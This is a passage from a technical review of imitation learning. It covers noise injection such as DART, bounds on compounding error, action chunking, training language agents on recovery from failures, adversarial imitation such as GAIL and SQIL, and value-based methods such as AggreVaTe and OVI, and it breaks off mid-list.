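The method assumes that each state has one right action. A driver might pass an obstacle on either side, and a policy that averages the two would aim straight at it. The policy's distance from both choices would also count as error and make the noise too strong. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (Oh, Sasaki and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by fitting several alternative policies and the noise together. The test task was to sweep two boxes off a table, in either order.

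### What the theory guarantees

Laskey and colleagues justify the fit with a bound on covariate shift. Let L be the learner's total disagreement with the expert over an episode, where each step counts between 0 and 1. Then

|L on the disturbed expert's states − L on the learner's states| ≤ T √(KL / 2).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Here it is the average, over the learner's drives, of the logarithm of the drive's probability under the learner divided by its probability under the disturbed expert. It is zero if the two drive alike and infinite if the learner does things that the expert would never do, which happens in plain cloning as soon as the learner makes a mistake. Gaussian noise makes the divergence finite by giving every action some probability.

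This guarantee is weak. The left side can never exceed T, so the bound is informative only if KL is below 2, and KL adds up over the steps of the episode. Suppose the learner's steering is as noisy as the disturbed expert's, but its average is off by one standard deviation of the noise at every step. Each step then adds one half to KL, so the bound is uninformative after four steps. The result is more useful as a reason to make the disturbed expert resemble the learner than as a guarantee of performance.

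The relevant divergence is the final policy's divergence from the expert, but the final policy doesn't exist until the data have been collected. DART uses the current policy and the expert's drives as substitutes. Laskey and colleagues note that noise brings no improvement if the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data.

### Simulated walkers and a cluttered cupboard

Laskey and colleagues compared DART with DAgger and cloning on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: Walker, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Humanoid. The task was to move forward without falling. The experts were neural networks trained with TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, so the learners received no reward themselves but copied policies that had been trained with one. To make copying harder, the researchers used only 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration.

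DART matched DAgger's performance on all four robots, while cloning did worse on Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time, mostly because DAgger retrained its policy after every demonstration. A version of DAgger that retrained as rarely as DART did much worse on Humanoid.

During data collection on Humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's total reward by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert. Such poor performance is harmless in simulation, but a real humanoid robot would have spent much of that time falling over.

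Laskey and colleagues found that unfitted noise, equally strong on every control, performed poorly, and they concluded that the level of noise needs optimizing. Results in their appendix suggest that the noise's size matters more than its direction. Noise with a randomly drawn covariance did as well as DART when its mean squared size was 0.5, but much worse at 0.005 and at 5 to 10. The equal noise had a variance of 1 on each control, so its mean squared size was 3 on Hopper and 17 on Humanoid, which is 6 and 34 times the size that worked.

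A second study used human experts. A Toyota robot had to push food packages aside in a cupboard to clear a path to a mustard bottle. Four people with experience in robotics, but not in imitation learning, each gave 10 demonstrations without noise and then 30 more under each of three conditions. Each policy was trained on 40 demonstrations in total.

| Noise in the last 30 demonstrations | Success rate |
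|---|---|
| None (cloning) | 49% |
| α at three times the measured error | 79% |
| α at six times the measured error | 72% |

The trials counted a clear path as success, and a fixed motion did the grasping. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise may have been too strong for the people to handle, but with only four people and 20 test runs per policy, the gap between success rates of 79% and 72% could also be chance. The theory assumes that noise doesn't change the expert's choices, which is safe for a neural network but less so for a person whose joystick commands are being disturbed.

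### When errors grow exponentially

In the T²ε bound for cloning, ε is how often the learner's action differs from the expert's. That makes sense for the buttons in Super Mario Bros. but not for a steering wheel, where a learner might always be within a tenth of a degree of the expert's angle and never match it exactly. In that case ε is 1 and the bound is useless.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures the size of the errors instead and reaches a much more pessimistic result. It considers *stable* systems, in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody controls the system and when the expert does. Even in some of these systems, a cloned policy's error grows at least as fast as 1.05^T over T steps, up to a ceiling, which is a factor of about 130 over 100 steps. The result covers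 all policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with or without added random noise that doesn't depend on the state.

The proof relies on two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Each has two quantities to control, and the first is zero whenever the learner gets to see how the expert handles the second. The learner can copy that part, but it has to guess how to react to an error in the first quantity. Let a be the strength of its reaction. For one choice of the constants, an error x becomes

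(1.5 + a)x in one system and (−0.875 + a)x in the other

at the next step. The error shrinks only if the number in brackets is between −1 and 1, and no value of a achieves this in both systems. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes the error grow by about 19% a step in each.

Doing nothing would be safe, since both systems settle by themselves. The first system settles because its second quantity damps its first. The expert's actions cancel this damping, so a learner that copies the expert also removes it, but without knowing what the expert would have replaced it with. In simulations of a system built this way, purely random actions eventually did better than every learned policy. The cloned policy also got worse at the task during training, even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell.

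Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the result applies to any method that learns only from the expert's recordings, even one that knows the cost function. Such a learner could work out from the cost that the growing error is bad, but not which reaction would stop it. If the system is unstable without control, the error can double at every step, and no method limited to these recordings can prevent it.

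Better data can limit how fast plain cloning's error grows. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error grows at most in proportion to the horizon if the expert's states are spread out enough around its usual path and the expert can recover from disturbances. Adding random noise to the expert's actions is one way to get this spread, provided that the actions can push the system in every direction.

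### Fixed noise, or acting without looking

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that two practices already common in robotics avoid the exponential growth.

*Action chunking* means predicting several actions at once and carrying them out without observing the state in between. If the system is stable without control, long enough chunks keep the error from growing with the horizon. On the gutter-shaped road, for example, the car slides back to the center unless the policy reacts wrongly to being off center. A policy that observes the state less often has fewer chances to react wrongly.

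In simulated tests on hanging up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply. Predicting long chunks but carrying out only the first action of each did not have the same effect. Chunking often suits robot arms because a low-level controller already moves the hand to the position the policy outputs. It worked very badly on Half-Cheetah, which has no such controller.

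For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend a simpler form of noise injection than DART. The noise is equally strong in all directions, and its size is fixed in advance without using the learner's errors. All the data come from a single round. They prove that the learner's error then grows at most in proportion to the horizon, if the expert can recover from disturbances and both the system and the policies respond smoothly.

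Undirected noise is enough because the system amplifies disturbances more in some directions than in others. The expert is pushed furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the recordings contain the most corrections where the learner most needs them. The recordings provide little coverage of directions where errors die away, but mistakes there do little harm.

Two details turn out to matter:

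- The labels have to be the actions the expert chose, not the disturbed ones that the robot carried out. In tests on Half-Cheetah with strong noise, training on the disturbed actions was catastrophic.
- Some of the demonstrations should have no noise (half of them, in the theorem). Disturbed drives don't average out to the undisturbed one, so a learner that sees only disturbed drives can keep an error that more data will not remove.

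On Half-Cheetah, this recipe did about as well as DAgger and DART. On Humanoid, it was reliable, while the other two sometimes did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse results to DAgger's early policies controlling the humanoid poorly and to DART shaping its noise too aggressively.

This seems to contradict Laskey and colleagues' finding that equal noise does badly, but the two studies used different amounts of noise. The strong noise in the Half-Cheetah tests moved each control by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas the earlier study used a standard deviation of 1. Both results are consistent with moderate noise working in almost any direction. Someone still has to determine what counts as moderate, and DART has the advantage of estimating it from the learner's errors. Zhang and colleagues also caution that equal noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

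### Keeping a failed step in view without copying it

The rule about labels has a counterpart in training *language agents*, language models that act by calling tools such as a database search. An agent's state includes the conversation so far, so a failed call remains part of every later state. Training on the whole transcript teaches the agent to make the failed call as well as to recover from it, but deleting the call removes the mistake that the recovery responds to.

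*Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the failed call and the error message in the agent's input but leaves the call out of the training loss. In one example, a customer-service agent looks up an account by email and receives the reply "user not found". The agent then asks for the customer's name and ZIP code and uses them to find the account. The loss includes the agent's question and the second lookup, but not the first lookup.

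Such recoveries are rare in ordinary data. Only 10% of 34,772 candidate interactions contained a usable decision after a real error. Hu and colleagues therefore also build tasks in which a tool will reject a request, so that the teacher model has to find another way. This serves the same purpose as shoving the wheel, though the obstacle is part of the task and not random.

Unlike DART, the method uses the outcome of the task, though not as a reward. An agent's decision counts toward the loss only if the whole interaction eventually succeeded according to the environment's own checker, so the agent copies only recoveries that worked.

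Training on the resulting data raised the average score on three tool-use benchmarks by 17 to 30 points for five models of different sizes. It is unclear how much the treatment of failed calls contributed. In the closest comparison, the average score of a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 65.2% to 68.0% when the full set of checks replaced looser rules for choosing training targets, but several rules changed at once and each version was run only once.

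*RS-Claw-Evolution* (Ouyang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar mask for agents that analyze satellite data, before a further stage of reinforcement learning. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) applies the idea to written reasoning. The model is given a line of reasoning that has gone wrong and trains only on the continuation that corrects it.

### Mistakes that the noise does not resemble

Noise produces corrections only for the places it pushes the expert to. A learner with a systematic error may end up somewhere else. Suppose the learner always steers slightly too far right, so each step moves the car one centimeter further off course. Without any correction, the car would be 50 centimeters off after 50 steps. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, typically leaving the car only about 7 centimeters off.

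DART's covariance formula doesn't distinguish between these cases. For a constant error, it produces noise that is as strong as the error but keeps changing direction. An engineer could increase α until random pushes reached 50 centimeters, but each push would need to be about seven times as strong, and the driver would struggle to steer. A steady push to the right would work better in this case, but someone would have to notice the bias first.

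Small steering disturbances don't reproduce every kind of error. A learner that misreads a junction takes the wrong branch every time, but a disturbed expert will hardly ever go down that branch, because it sees the junction and corrects in time. DART would not detect the problem either, since it measures the learner's errors only on roads that the expert has driven. The guarantees by Zhang and colleagues are limited in the same way, because they concern how to stop small errors near the expert's path from growing.

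The same concern arises for language agents. An earlier method, TermiGen, inserts hand-written errors into transcripts and trains agents on the recoveries. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) object that such errors may differ from the ones an agent makes by itself. They let a 9-billion-parameter model attempt tasks in a computer terminal and saved the machine's state whenever the model failed. A stronger model, told that the attempt had failed but not why, then took over from that state and had to find and repair the damage.

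Xie and colleagues kept about 10,000 recoveries after discarding those that failed the task's tests or had other flaws. They trained the smaller model on 6,000 of them, with its own failed attempt as input and only the stronger model's actions as targets. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of terminal tasks, rose from 20.2% to 25.8%. They did not train the same model on inserted errors or on demonstrations that started from a clean machine, so the gain doesn't show that natural failures are better training data than either.

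This is closer to DAgger than to noise injection, because the learner's own behavior determines where the corrections start. As with DAgger, the learner's failures change as it improves. Xie and colleagues handled that by switching to reinforcement learning, in which the model practiced recovering from its latest failures and received a reward when it completed the task. Its success rate rose to 34.8%, compared with 28.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. In four of the five error categories they examined, the final model still recovered at most 32% of the time.

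## Adversarial imitation: matching the expert's distribution of states and actions

DAgger and noise injection both need an expert to help collect the data. Like behavior cloning, *adversarial imitation* needs only a fixed set of ordinary recordings, but the learner also practices in the environment, and nobody has to label the situations the learner gets into. A second model, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the learner's behavior from the expert's, and the learner uses reinforcement learning to make the two harder to tell apart. Much of the later work builds on GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016).

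### What a perfect match would settle

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is how often it visits each pair of state and action, with later visits counting for less:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σ γ^t P(s_t = s), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and P(s_t = s) is the probability that it is in state s at step t. The *discount* γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so the entries of ρ also add up to 10.

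Dividing the occupancy measure of a state-action pair by the total for that state gives the probability that the policy takes that action there. If the measure is 8 for driving straight at the lane center and 2 for steering left there, the policy steers left at the center with probability 2/10. For any cost function c, the measure also determines the expected total cost, which is the sum of ρ(s, a) · c(s, a) over all pairs. Two policies with the same measure therefore do equally well under every cost function, including the true one, which the learner never sees.

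However, the division only works for states that the policy visits, because in other states it is zero divided by zero. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, prove that policies with equal measures act alike in the states they visit, and show how badly a learner can do in the others. In a game with several players, an opponent who changes strategy can push the learner into states that no demonstration covers, where even a perfect match guarantees nothing. Likewise, if an expert never leaves the center of the lane, a perfect match doesn't determine what the learner would do at the edge. Any ability to recover must therefore come from training before the match is reached.

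### The learned cost as a price

Ho and Ermon worked out which policy results from inverse reinforcement learning, that is, from fitting a cost to the expert's behavior and then optimizing it. The version they analyze looks for a cost that is low for the expert and high for every other policy:

maximize over c: [min over π of (E_π[c] − H(π))] − E_expert[c] − ψ(c).

E[c] is the expected total discounted cost, and the entropy H(π) measures how random the policy's choices are. The penalty ψ(c) discourages some cost functions, so that the method doesn't overfit a few recordings. Ho and Ermon prove that reinforcement learning on the resulting cost gives the policy that solves

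minimize over π: ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_expert) − H(π).

The function ψ*, derived from ψ, measures how far apart the two occupancy measures are. The cost function no longer appears. Inferring a cost and then optimizing it is equivalent to matching occupancy measures directly, and the choice of penalty determines only how much each mismatch counts.

Without a penalty, the match is exact. The task is then to find the most random policy whose measure equals the expert's for every pair of state and action. A standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a price, or *dual variable*, to each of these constraints:

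L = −H(ρ) + Σ c(s, a) · [ρ(s, a) − ρ_expert(s, a)].

The inferred cost of taking action a in state s is c(s, a). If the learner spends more time at the lane edge than the expert does, the cost of being there rises, and a learner that minimizes its total cost will go there less. The cost falls in states the learner visits less often than the expert does. Ho and Ermon interpret traditional inverse reinforcement learning as a series of these cost adjustments, with a full run of reinforcement learning after each one.

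A reward that makes the learner match the expert's distribution of states and actions need not be what the expert cared about. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) likewise note that GAIL's rewards may not correspond to any true reward, even when they produce the right behavior.

### The algorithm

Exact matching is impractical with a few recordings. They contain only a tiny fraction of the states that the expert might visit, and the learner would have to stay out of all the others. GAIL therefore uses a penalty for which ψ* becomes, up to a constant, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. This depends on how well the best possible classifier could tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and a neural network can stand in for that classifier. Each round has four steps:

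1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Update the discriminator. Its output D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert, so training raises it on the expert's pairs and lowers it on the learner's.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)), which is larger the more expert-like the pair looks.
4. For each action, add up the discounted rewards from that step onward, and change the policy to make actions with higher totals more likely.

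(Ho and Ermon instead define D as the probability that the pair came from the learner, and minimize a cost.) The fourth step is a *policy gradient* step. GAIL uses TRPO, which limits how much the policy can change in each update.

The discriminator scores one state-action pair at a time, but the policy update also depends on the scores of the pairs that follow. This brings back the credit assignment problem that DAgger avoids. Ho and Ermon note that their learner has to explore randomly to find out which actions bring its behavior closer to the expert's, whereas DAgger can query the expert for those actions.

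### Scores with few demonstrations

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, mostly robots that have to move forward. As in the DART experiments, they made the experts with TRPO, here by running it on each task's true cost function. Some of the average scores, where higher is better:

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
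| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11 | −67 | −4 |

On Reacher, where an arm has to touch a target, GAIL with four demonstrations did worse than random actions, which score −43. An entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32, still well below behavioral cloning's score.

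These benchmarks have been criticized as easy, and the setup favored GAIL because each demonstration was a recording thinned to about 50 state-action pairs. Kostrikov and colleagues, who thinned theirs in the same way, remark that cloning is competitive with GAIL when trained on the full recordings.

GAIL reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but it still requires a lot of interaction with the environment. It took 25 million steps on Hopper and 75 million on Humanoid, which, according to Ho and Ermon, is comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true cost.

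Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, varied the episode length on Hopper, using a single demonstration. Cloning fell short of the expert by about 3 points over 100 steps, 2,543 over 1,000 steps and 6,241 over 2,000. A method closely related to GAIL stayed within about 35 points of the expert at every length. One would expect this if the method prevents errors from compounding, but a total score can't show whether the robot avoided stumbling or stumbled and recovered.

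### Why the learner steers back from the edge

Suppose the expert always drives at the center of the lane, and at some point in training the learned reward is 1 at the center and 0 at the edge. The discount is 0.9. The learner has drifted to the edge. If it steers back, it will be at the center from the next step on. If it holds its course, it will stay at the edge. The two choices are worth

steering back: 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9

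holding course: 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0.

Both actions give zero immediate reward, so they differ only in the rewards from later steps. With a discount factor of 0, they would be equally good.

A cloned policy has no data from the edge, and in adversarial imitation, unlike in DAgger, no expert labels the correct action there. The learner has to reach the edge, steer back by chance, and collect the higher rewards that follow. The policy gradient step then makes steering back more likely, even though nobody has demonstrated or described the recovery.

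Nobody has scored the learner's lane-keeping, so there is no task reward. But the learner does maximize a long-run reward, and it learns to recover as a result. GAIL is therefore an example of error correction without a task reward, but not without reward maximization. The finished policy, however, does no planning with the learned reward.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, tested this account of recovery with a method that closely resembles the lane example. It has no discriminator. The reward is always 1 for the demonstrated actions in the demonstrated states, and 0 for everything the learner does in practice. In the game Lunar Lander, they started the spacecraft either where the demonstrations did or in a position that no demonstration had visited:

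| Method | Success from the usual start | Success from the new start |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 93% | 7% |
| GAIL | 93% | 67% |
| SQIL | 88% | 89% |
| SQIL with a discount of 0 | 84% | 41% |
| SQIL without practice | 87% | 12% |

Setting the discount to 0 makes an action's value independent of where it leads. This barely changed the success rate from the usual start but cut it by more than half from the new one, to 41%. That is still far above cloning's 7%, so looking ahead doesn't explain the entire gain. The learners that practiced also practiced from the new start, so although they found their own way back to familiar states, the test doesn't show how they would perform from a position they had never practiced from.

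GAIL did badly in the same comparison on a car-racing game played from images. When the car started at a right angle to the track, the cloned policy tended to drive straight on into the grass, while SQIL turned the car back onto the road and scored 375, compared with the expert's 480. GAIL scored −97, worse than random actions. It also failed from the usual start, where cloning did almost as well as the expert. Reddy and colleagues attribute GAIL's failures to the difficulty of training a discriminator on images.

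They also show that SQIL's update is almost the same as that of cloning with an added penalty. The penalty pushes the value of each action toward the discounted value of the state it leads to, so high values spread from the demonstrated states to states from which the learner can reach them. The method can therefore be described as either reinforcement learning with a constant reward or regularized copying. Either way, an action's value depends on its consequences, unlike in plain cloning.

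### How later steps correct earlier ones

A small example from Xu and colleagues shows the effect for a learner that already knows where each action leads and so needs no trial and error. An episode has two steps and starts in state A or state B with equal probability. The expert's action leads to A or B, again with equal probability. The only other action leads to a bad state that the learner cannot leave. Both of the two demonstrations start in A, so the learner has no data about B at the first step, and a cloned policy chooses at random there.

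Now let the learner match the expert's frequencies instead, and let β be the probability that it chooses the expert's action in B at the first step. Adding up the absolute differences between its frequencies and those in the demonstrations gives

1 at the first step, and 1 − β at the second.

The first number doesn't depend on β, because the demonstrations contain no actions in B. The second does, because a wrong action puts the learner in the bad state, which the expert never visits. The total is smallest when β is 1, so a learner that minimizes it always chooses the expert's action in B, even though it has no example there.

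Mistakes here can't be undone, so the learner is avoiding an error in an unfamiliar state, not recovering from one. Xu and colleagues prove that in longer episodes of this kind, too, the matching policy chooses correctly in every good state until the last step, when there are no later states to guide it. Its expected loss is therefore at most about one step's reward, however long the episode.

The benefit disappears if actions have no effect on later states. Suppose the learner starts in one of two states with equal probability and stays there, but only 4 of the 10 demonstrations happen to start in the first. The learner could then choose the wrong action in that state a fifth of the time and match the recorded frequencies just as closely as if it always chose the right one. Cloning would avoid this mistake because it fits the actions in each state separately.

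### A reward that fades as the learner improves

The best possible discriminator has a simple formula, which Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give in the survey *Learning from Observation*:

D(s, a) = ρ_expert(s, a) / (ρ_expert(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)).

If the learner matches the expert perfectly, D is 1/2 for every state-action pair they visit. The discriminator can do no better than guess, and every action the learner takes earns the same reward. (An entropy bonus would preserve some differences in the learned cost, but Ho and Ermon used one only on Reacher.) The learned reward therefore gives the learner no further guidance once it has caught up with the expert, whereas a task reward would continue to favor better driving.

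The values of 1 and 0 in the lane example therefore hold only while the learner still spends time at the edge. Once it stops going there, the discriminator no longer receives examples from the edge, and how closely the learner matches the expert's distribution no longer depends on whether its policy could recover from there.

A reward that is the same at every step favors no action over another if all episodes are equally long, but it does affect which actions are favored if episodes can end early.

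### Rewards for surviving or for ending early

Kostrikov and colleagues found that popular reward formulas have a built-in preference of this kind. A walking robot's episode ends when it falls, and a reaching task ends when the arm gets to its target. Earlier methods implicitly counted everything after the end as zero. Whether zero is good or bad then depends on the formula:

| Reward | Sign | Built-in preference |
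|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | always positive | keep the episode going |
| log D | always negative | end the episode early |
| log D − log(1 − D) | either | end it early, at the start of training |

The third formula is from AIRL, a related method. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's behavior from the expert's, so the rewards are mostly negative and the learner can avoid them by ending the episode sooner.

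To see how much the first formula contributes by itself, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every state and action on Hopper. The robot then received the same reward, about 0.69, for each step before it fell. Without demonstrations or a trained discriminator, it still reached a score of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's and more than cloning achieved.

The same formula can also prevent a learner from finishing a task. In driving terms, suppose the expert drives up to a parking space and parks. A learner drives up, reverses to where it started, drives up again and then parks. A fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.69 for driving up, 1.10 for parking and 0 for reversing, which the expert never does. With a discount of 0.99, the expert's route is worth

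0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78,

and the detour is worth

0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 ≈ 2.44.

The learner does better by driving up twice. In simulated tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, learners trained with this formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

The remedy is to treat "the episode is over" as a separate state, add it to the end of both the expert's and the learner's recordings, and have the discriminator score it like any other state. Being finished then looks expert-like and earns a reward if the expert finishes quickly, but not if the expert keeps walking. With this change, the robot arm learned the tasks from the same demonstrations.

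The bias also makes earlier results harder to interpret. The positive formula rewards a walking robot for staying upright, which is part of the task reward, so some of GAIL's success on Hopper may come from the choice of formula and not from the demonstrations. Reddy and colleagues saw something similar in the game Breakout, where the uncorrected version of GAIL beat SQIL. They point out that a preference for staying alive happens to be right for that game.

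### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The amount of practice needed is still the main practical obstacle. Kostrikov and colleagues had already cut it about tenfold by training on old experience as well as new. Ho and Ermon expected starting from a cloned policy to help a lot too, but later experiments found little benefit. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*. The discriminator starts out random, so even if the cloned policy is good, the first rewards can push it in the wrong direction and undo what it learned from cloning.

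Their solution is to take the first reward from the cloned policy too, by rewarding each action with the logarithm of the probability that the clone assigns to it. The justification assumes an expert that chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their long-run value. In that case

log π_expert(a|s) = r(s, a) − V(s) + E[V(next state)],

where r is the task reward and V is the long-run value of a state. When one compares two policies over a whole episode, the V terms cancel. A good copy of the expert's action probabilities would then be as useful as the task reward itself for ranking policies.

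But the copy is reliable only near the expert's states. The guarantee includes the largest ratio between how often the clone visits a state and how often the expert does. This ratio is infinite if the clone reaches a state the expert never visits, such as the lane edge. On eight simulated control tasks, again with experts that had learned from a task reward, the method learned at least as fast as earlier methods on every task and much faster on some. Pretraining only the policy made little difference.

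In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm guaranteed to halve the error with about twice as many demonstrations and practice episodes. Earlier guarantees for general problems required about four times as many of each. The error combines the gap in task performance with penalties for large rewards and for straying from a reference policy. Zhou, Li and colleagues also acknowledge that practice isn't always necessary, since cloning sometimes succeeds without it.

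Some recent methods combine the learned reward with direct instruction. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) supplements the discriminator's reward with a training term based on a teacher's actions. The learner then gets a reward for behaving like the expert and, as in DAgger, guidance on what to do in the situations it reaches.

Other methods don't use the expert's actions. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019) had the discriminator compare pairs of successive states. Single states would not be enough, since a car that circles a roundabout the wrong way passes through the same places as one that goes the right way. Several policies can still produce the same frequencies of these pairs, but Torabi and colleagues accept this because they want the learner to have the same effect on its environment as the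 expert, not to make the same movements. Burnwal and colleagues add that this approach allows a robot to learn from an expert with a different body. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026), Yang, Yan and colleagues report expert-level performance on simulated robots from one or a few recordings of states alone.

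## Imitators that learn to estimate outcomes

A DAgger label gives the expert's action but not how much worse another action would be. Several methods add an estimate of what each action leads to, which puts them between copying actions and maximizing a task reward. The earliest, AggreVaTe, measures these consequences with a task cost, while later methods use neither a task cost nor a task reward.

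### Weighing mistakes by what they cost

Ross and Bagnell illustrate DAgger's weakness with a road along a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert holds the wheel straight, which is easy to copy. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately can therefore agree with the expert in almost all the states it visits, and DAgger may learn that policy.

Milder versions of the problem arise whenever the learner can't avoid every mistake. Suppose a small network has to make either ten steering errors on an open plain, each with a penalty of 0.1, or one error on a narrow bridge, with a penalty of 30. DAgger counts disagreements with the expert, so it favors the single error on the bridge. A learner given the penalties would favor the ten errors on the plain, because their total penalty is only 1.

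AggreVaTe, short for Aggregate Values to Imitate, collects these costs. Each training example takes a whole episode:

1. The current policy drives until a randomly chosen step.
2. The car takes an exploratory action there, for example a random one.
3. The expert drives for the rest of the episode, and a computer adds up the costs from the exploratory action onward.
4. The state, the step number, the action and the total go into the dataset, and the next policy trains on all the data so far.

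The total is a sample of Q(s, a), the expected cost used to define the recoverability constant u. The learner can fit a model to these totals and pick the action with the lowest predicted cost. It can also train a classifier, giving more weight to higher-cost mistakes.

With unlimited data in each round and a no-regret learner, the guarantee approaches

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Tc

as the rounds go on. To find c, take the best policy in the learner's model class and compare its actions with the cheapest action in each state collected during training. The average extra cost is c. Frequent cheap mistakes barely raise it, while even rare expensive ones can raise it a lot. DAgger's bound, uTε, charges every disagreement at the highest possible price.

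AggreVaTe needs a task cost to compute the totals. The expert could instead estimate them directly, but would then have to judge future costs rather than just name an action. DAgger only needs the expert to name actions. It also gets more data from each episode, because an expert can label all 50 steps of a drive, while AggreVaTe obtains a single total. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and then refining the result with AggreVaTe.

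The totals can also be too optimistic, because they are calculated as if the expert takes over. Suppose a short road to the goal runs between two cliffs and a longer road is safe. The expert handles the short road easily, so turning onto it gets a good total. A learner that can't drive as precisely will take the same turn and eventually fall, even though it could have managed the long road.

Ross and Bagnell also describe the reverse arrangement, in which the expert drives first and the learner finishes. The totals then reflect the learner's own ability. But this is a form of reinforcement learning on the task cost, and the expert only brings the car to useful starting points.

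### What a learner can match

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) classifies imitation methods by what the learner matches. The learner isn't given the true cost function, but a designer may be able to specify a class of functions that contains it. If the learner and the expert have the same expected total, or *moment*, for every function in the class, they also have the same expected cost.

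Training is a game in which a discriminator finds the function on which the learner and the expert differ most, and the learner changes its policy to reduce that difference. Let ε be the difference per step that remains after training, measured on a fixed scale. The functions can score single steps or, if they are value functions, score an action by everything that follows it. A learner can match values in the expert's states or in its own.

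| What the learner matches | Practice needed? | Expert's answers needed during training? | Extra cost grows at most as | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of single steps | Yes | No | εT | GAIL, SQIL |
| Values in the expert's states | No | No | εT² | Behavior cloning |
| Values in the learner's states | Yes | Yes | εuT | DAgger, AggreVaTe |

Here u covers every function in the class, not just the true cost, so recoverability depends on both the expert and which functions the designer includes.

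The cliff example shows why practice helps. Suppose T is 50, ε is 0.01 and the car can go over the edge only at the first step. If the learner practices and matches the costs of single steps, the discriminator also has data from the steps after a fall. This ε then allows a fall in only about 1% of drives, for an average cost of 0.5. With the same ε, a learner that compares actions only in the expert's states could fall in half of all drives, as in the earlier fork-in-the-road example.

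However, ε in this table isn't the rate of disagreement with the expert, and a low disagreement rate may not make it small. If a car has a 1% chance of going over the edge at each step and nobody can bring it back, it spends 10.5 of its 50 steps at the bottom on average, however it was trained. Swamy and colleagues prove that in such tasks the learner's mistakes have to become rarer as the horizon grows.

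Matching the costs of single steps has a good bound and needs no expert during training, but it makes the learner's search harder. With three actions per step, each leading to a different state, there are 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible routes through 50 steps, and in the worst case the learner has to search all of them. Matching values is closer to choosing among three actions at one state per step, which gives 150 options in total.

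Swamy and colleagues also extended DAgger to match values. They tested this method, DAeQuIL, on a simulated drone flying through a forest, where the expert sometimes passes a tree on the left and sometimes on the right. DAgger learned the average of the two and crashed into the first tree it met, even with expert labels for its own flights. DAeQuIL got through the forest when the functions it used for matching registered swerving away from a tree in either direction. The researchers chose those functions, so they supplied some of the knowledge about which differences from the expert matter.

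*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) points out that the class must also contain the expert's actual value function. It adds that a learner can't play the game directly when the functions depend on information hidden from it.

### Matching the expert's results but not its route

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea of matching values in the states the learner visits into an algorithm, OVI (on-policy value-based imitation), with a guarantee on how much data it needs. OVI uses the same feedback as DAgger and no reward. It also needs a class of candidate value functions that includes the expert's true one.

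The method begins with an identity that follows from the comparison of T + 1 drives used for DAgger. Written with costs, it is

J(π) − J(π*) = Σ E[Σ_a (π(a|s_t) − π*(a|s_t)) · Q_t(s_t, a)], for t from 1 to T.

The expectation is over the states s_t that the learner visits. In each state, the inner sum compares the average cost of the learner's choice with that of the expert's, assuming the expert acts afterward. The learner doesn't know Q, but if Q is among the candidates, the true gap can't be larger than the gap under the least favorable candidate at each step. A policy that does nearly as well as the expert under every candidate therefore does nearly as well under the true Q.

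OVI trains a separate policy for each step of the episode, starting with the first:

1. Run the policies already trained for the earlier steps many times, and ask the expert for an action in each state they lead to.
2. Start with a policy that chooses all actions equally often.
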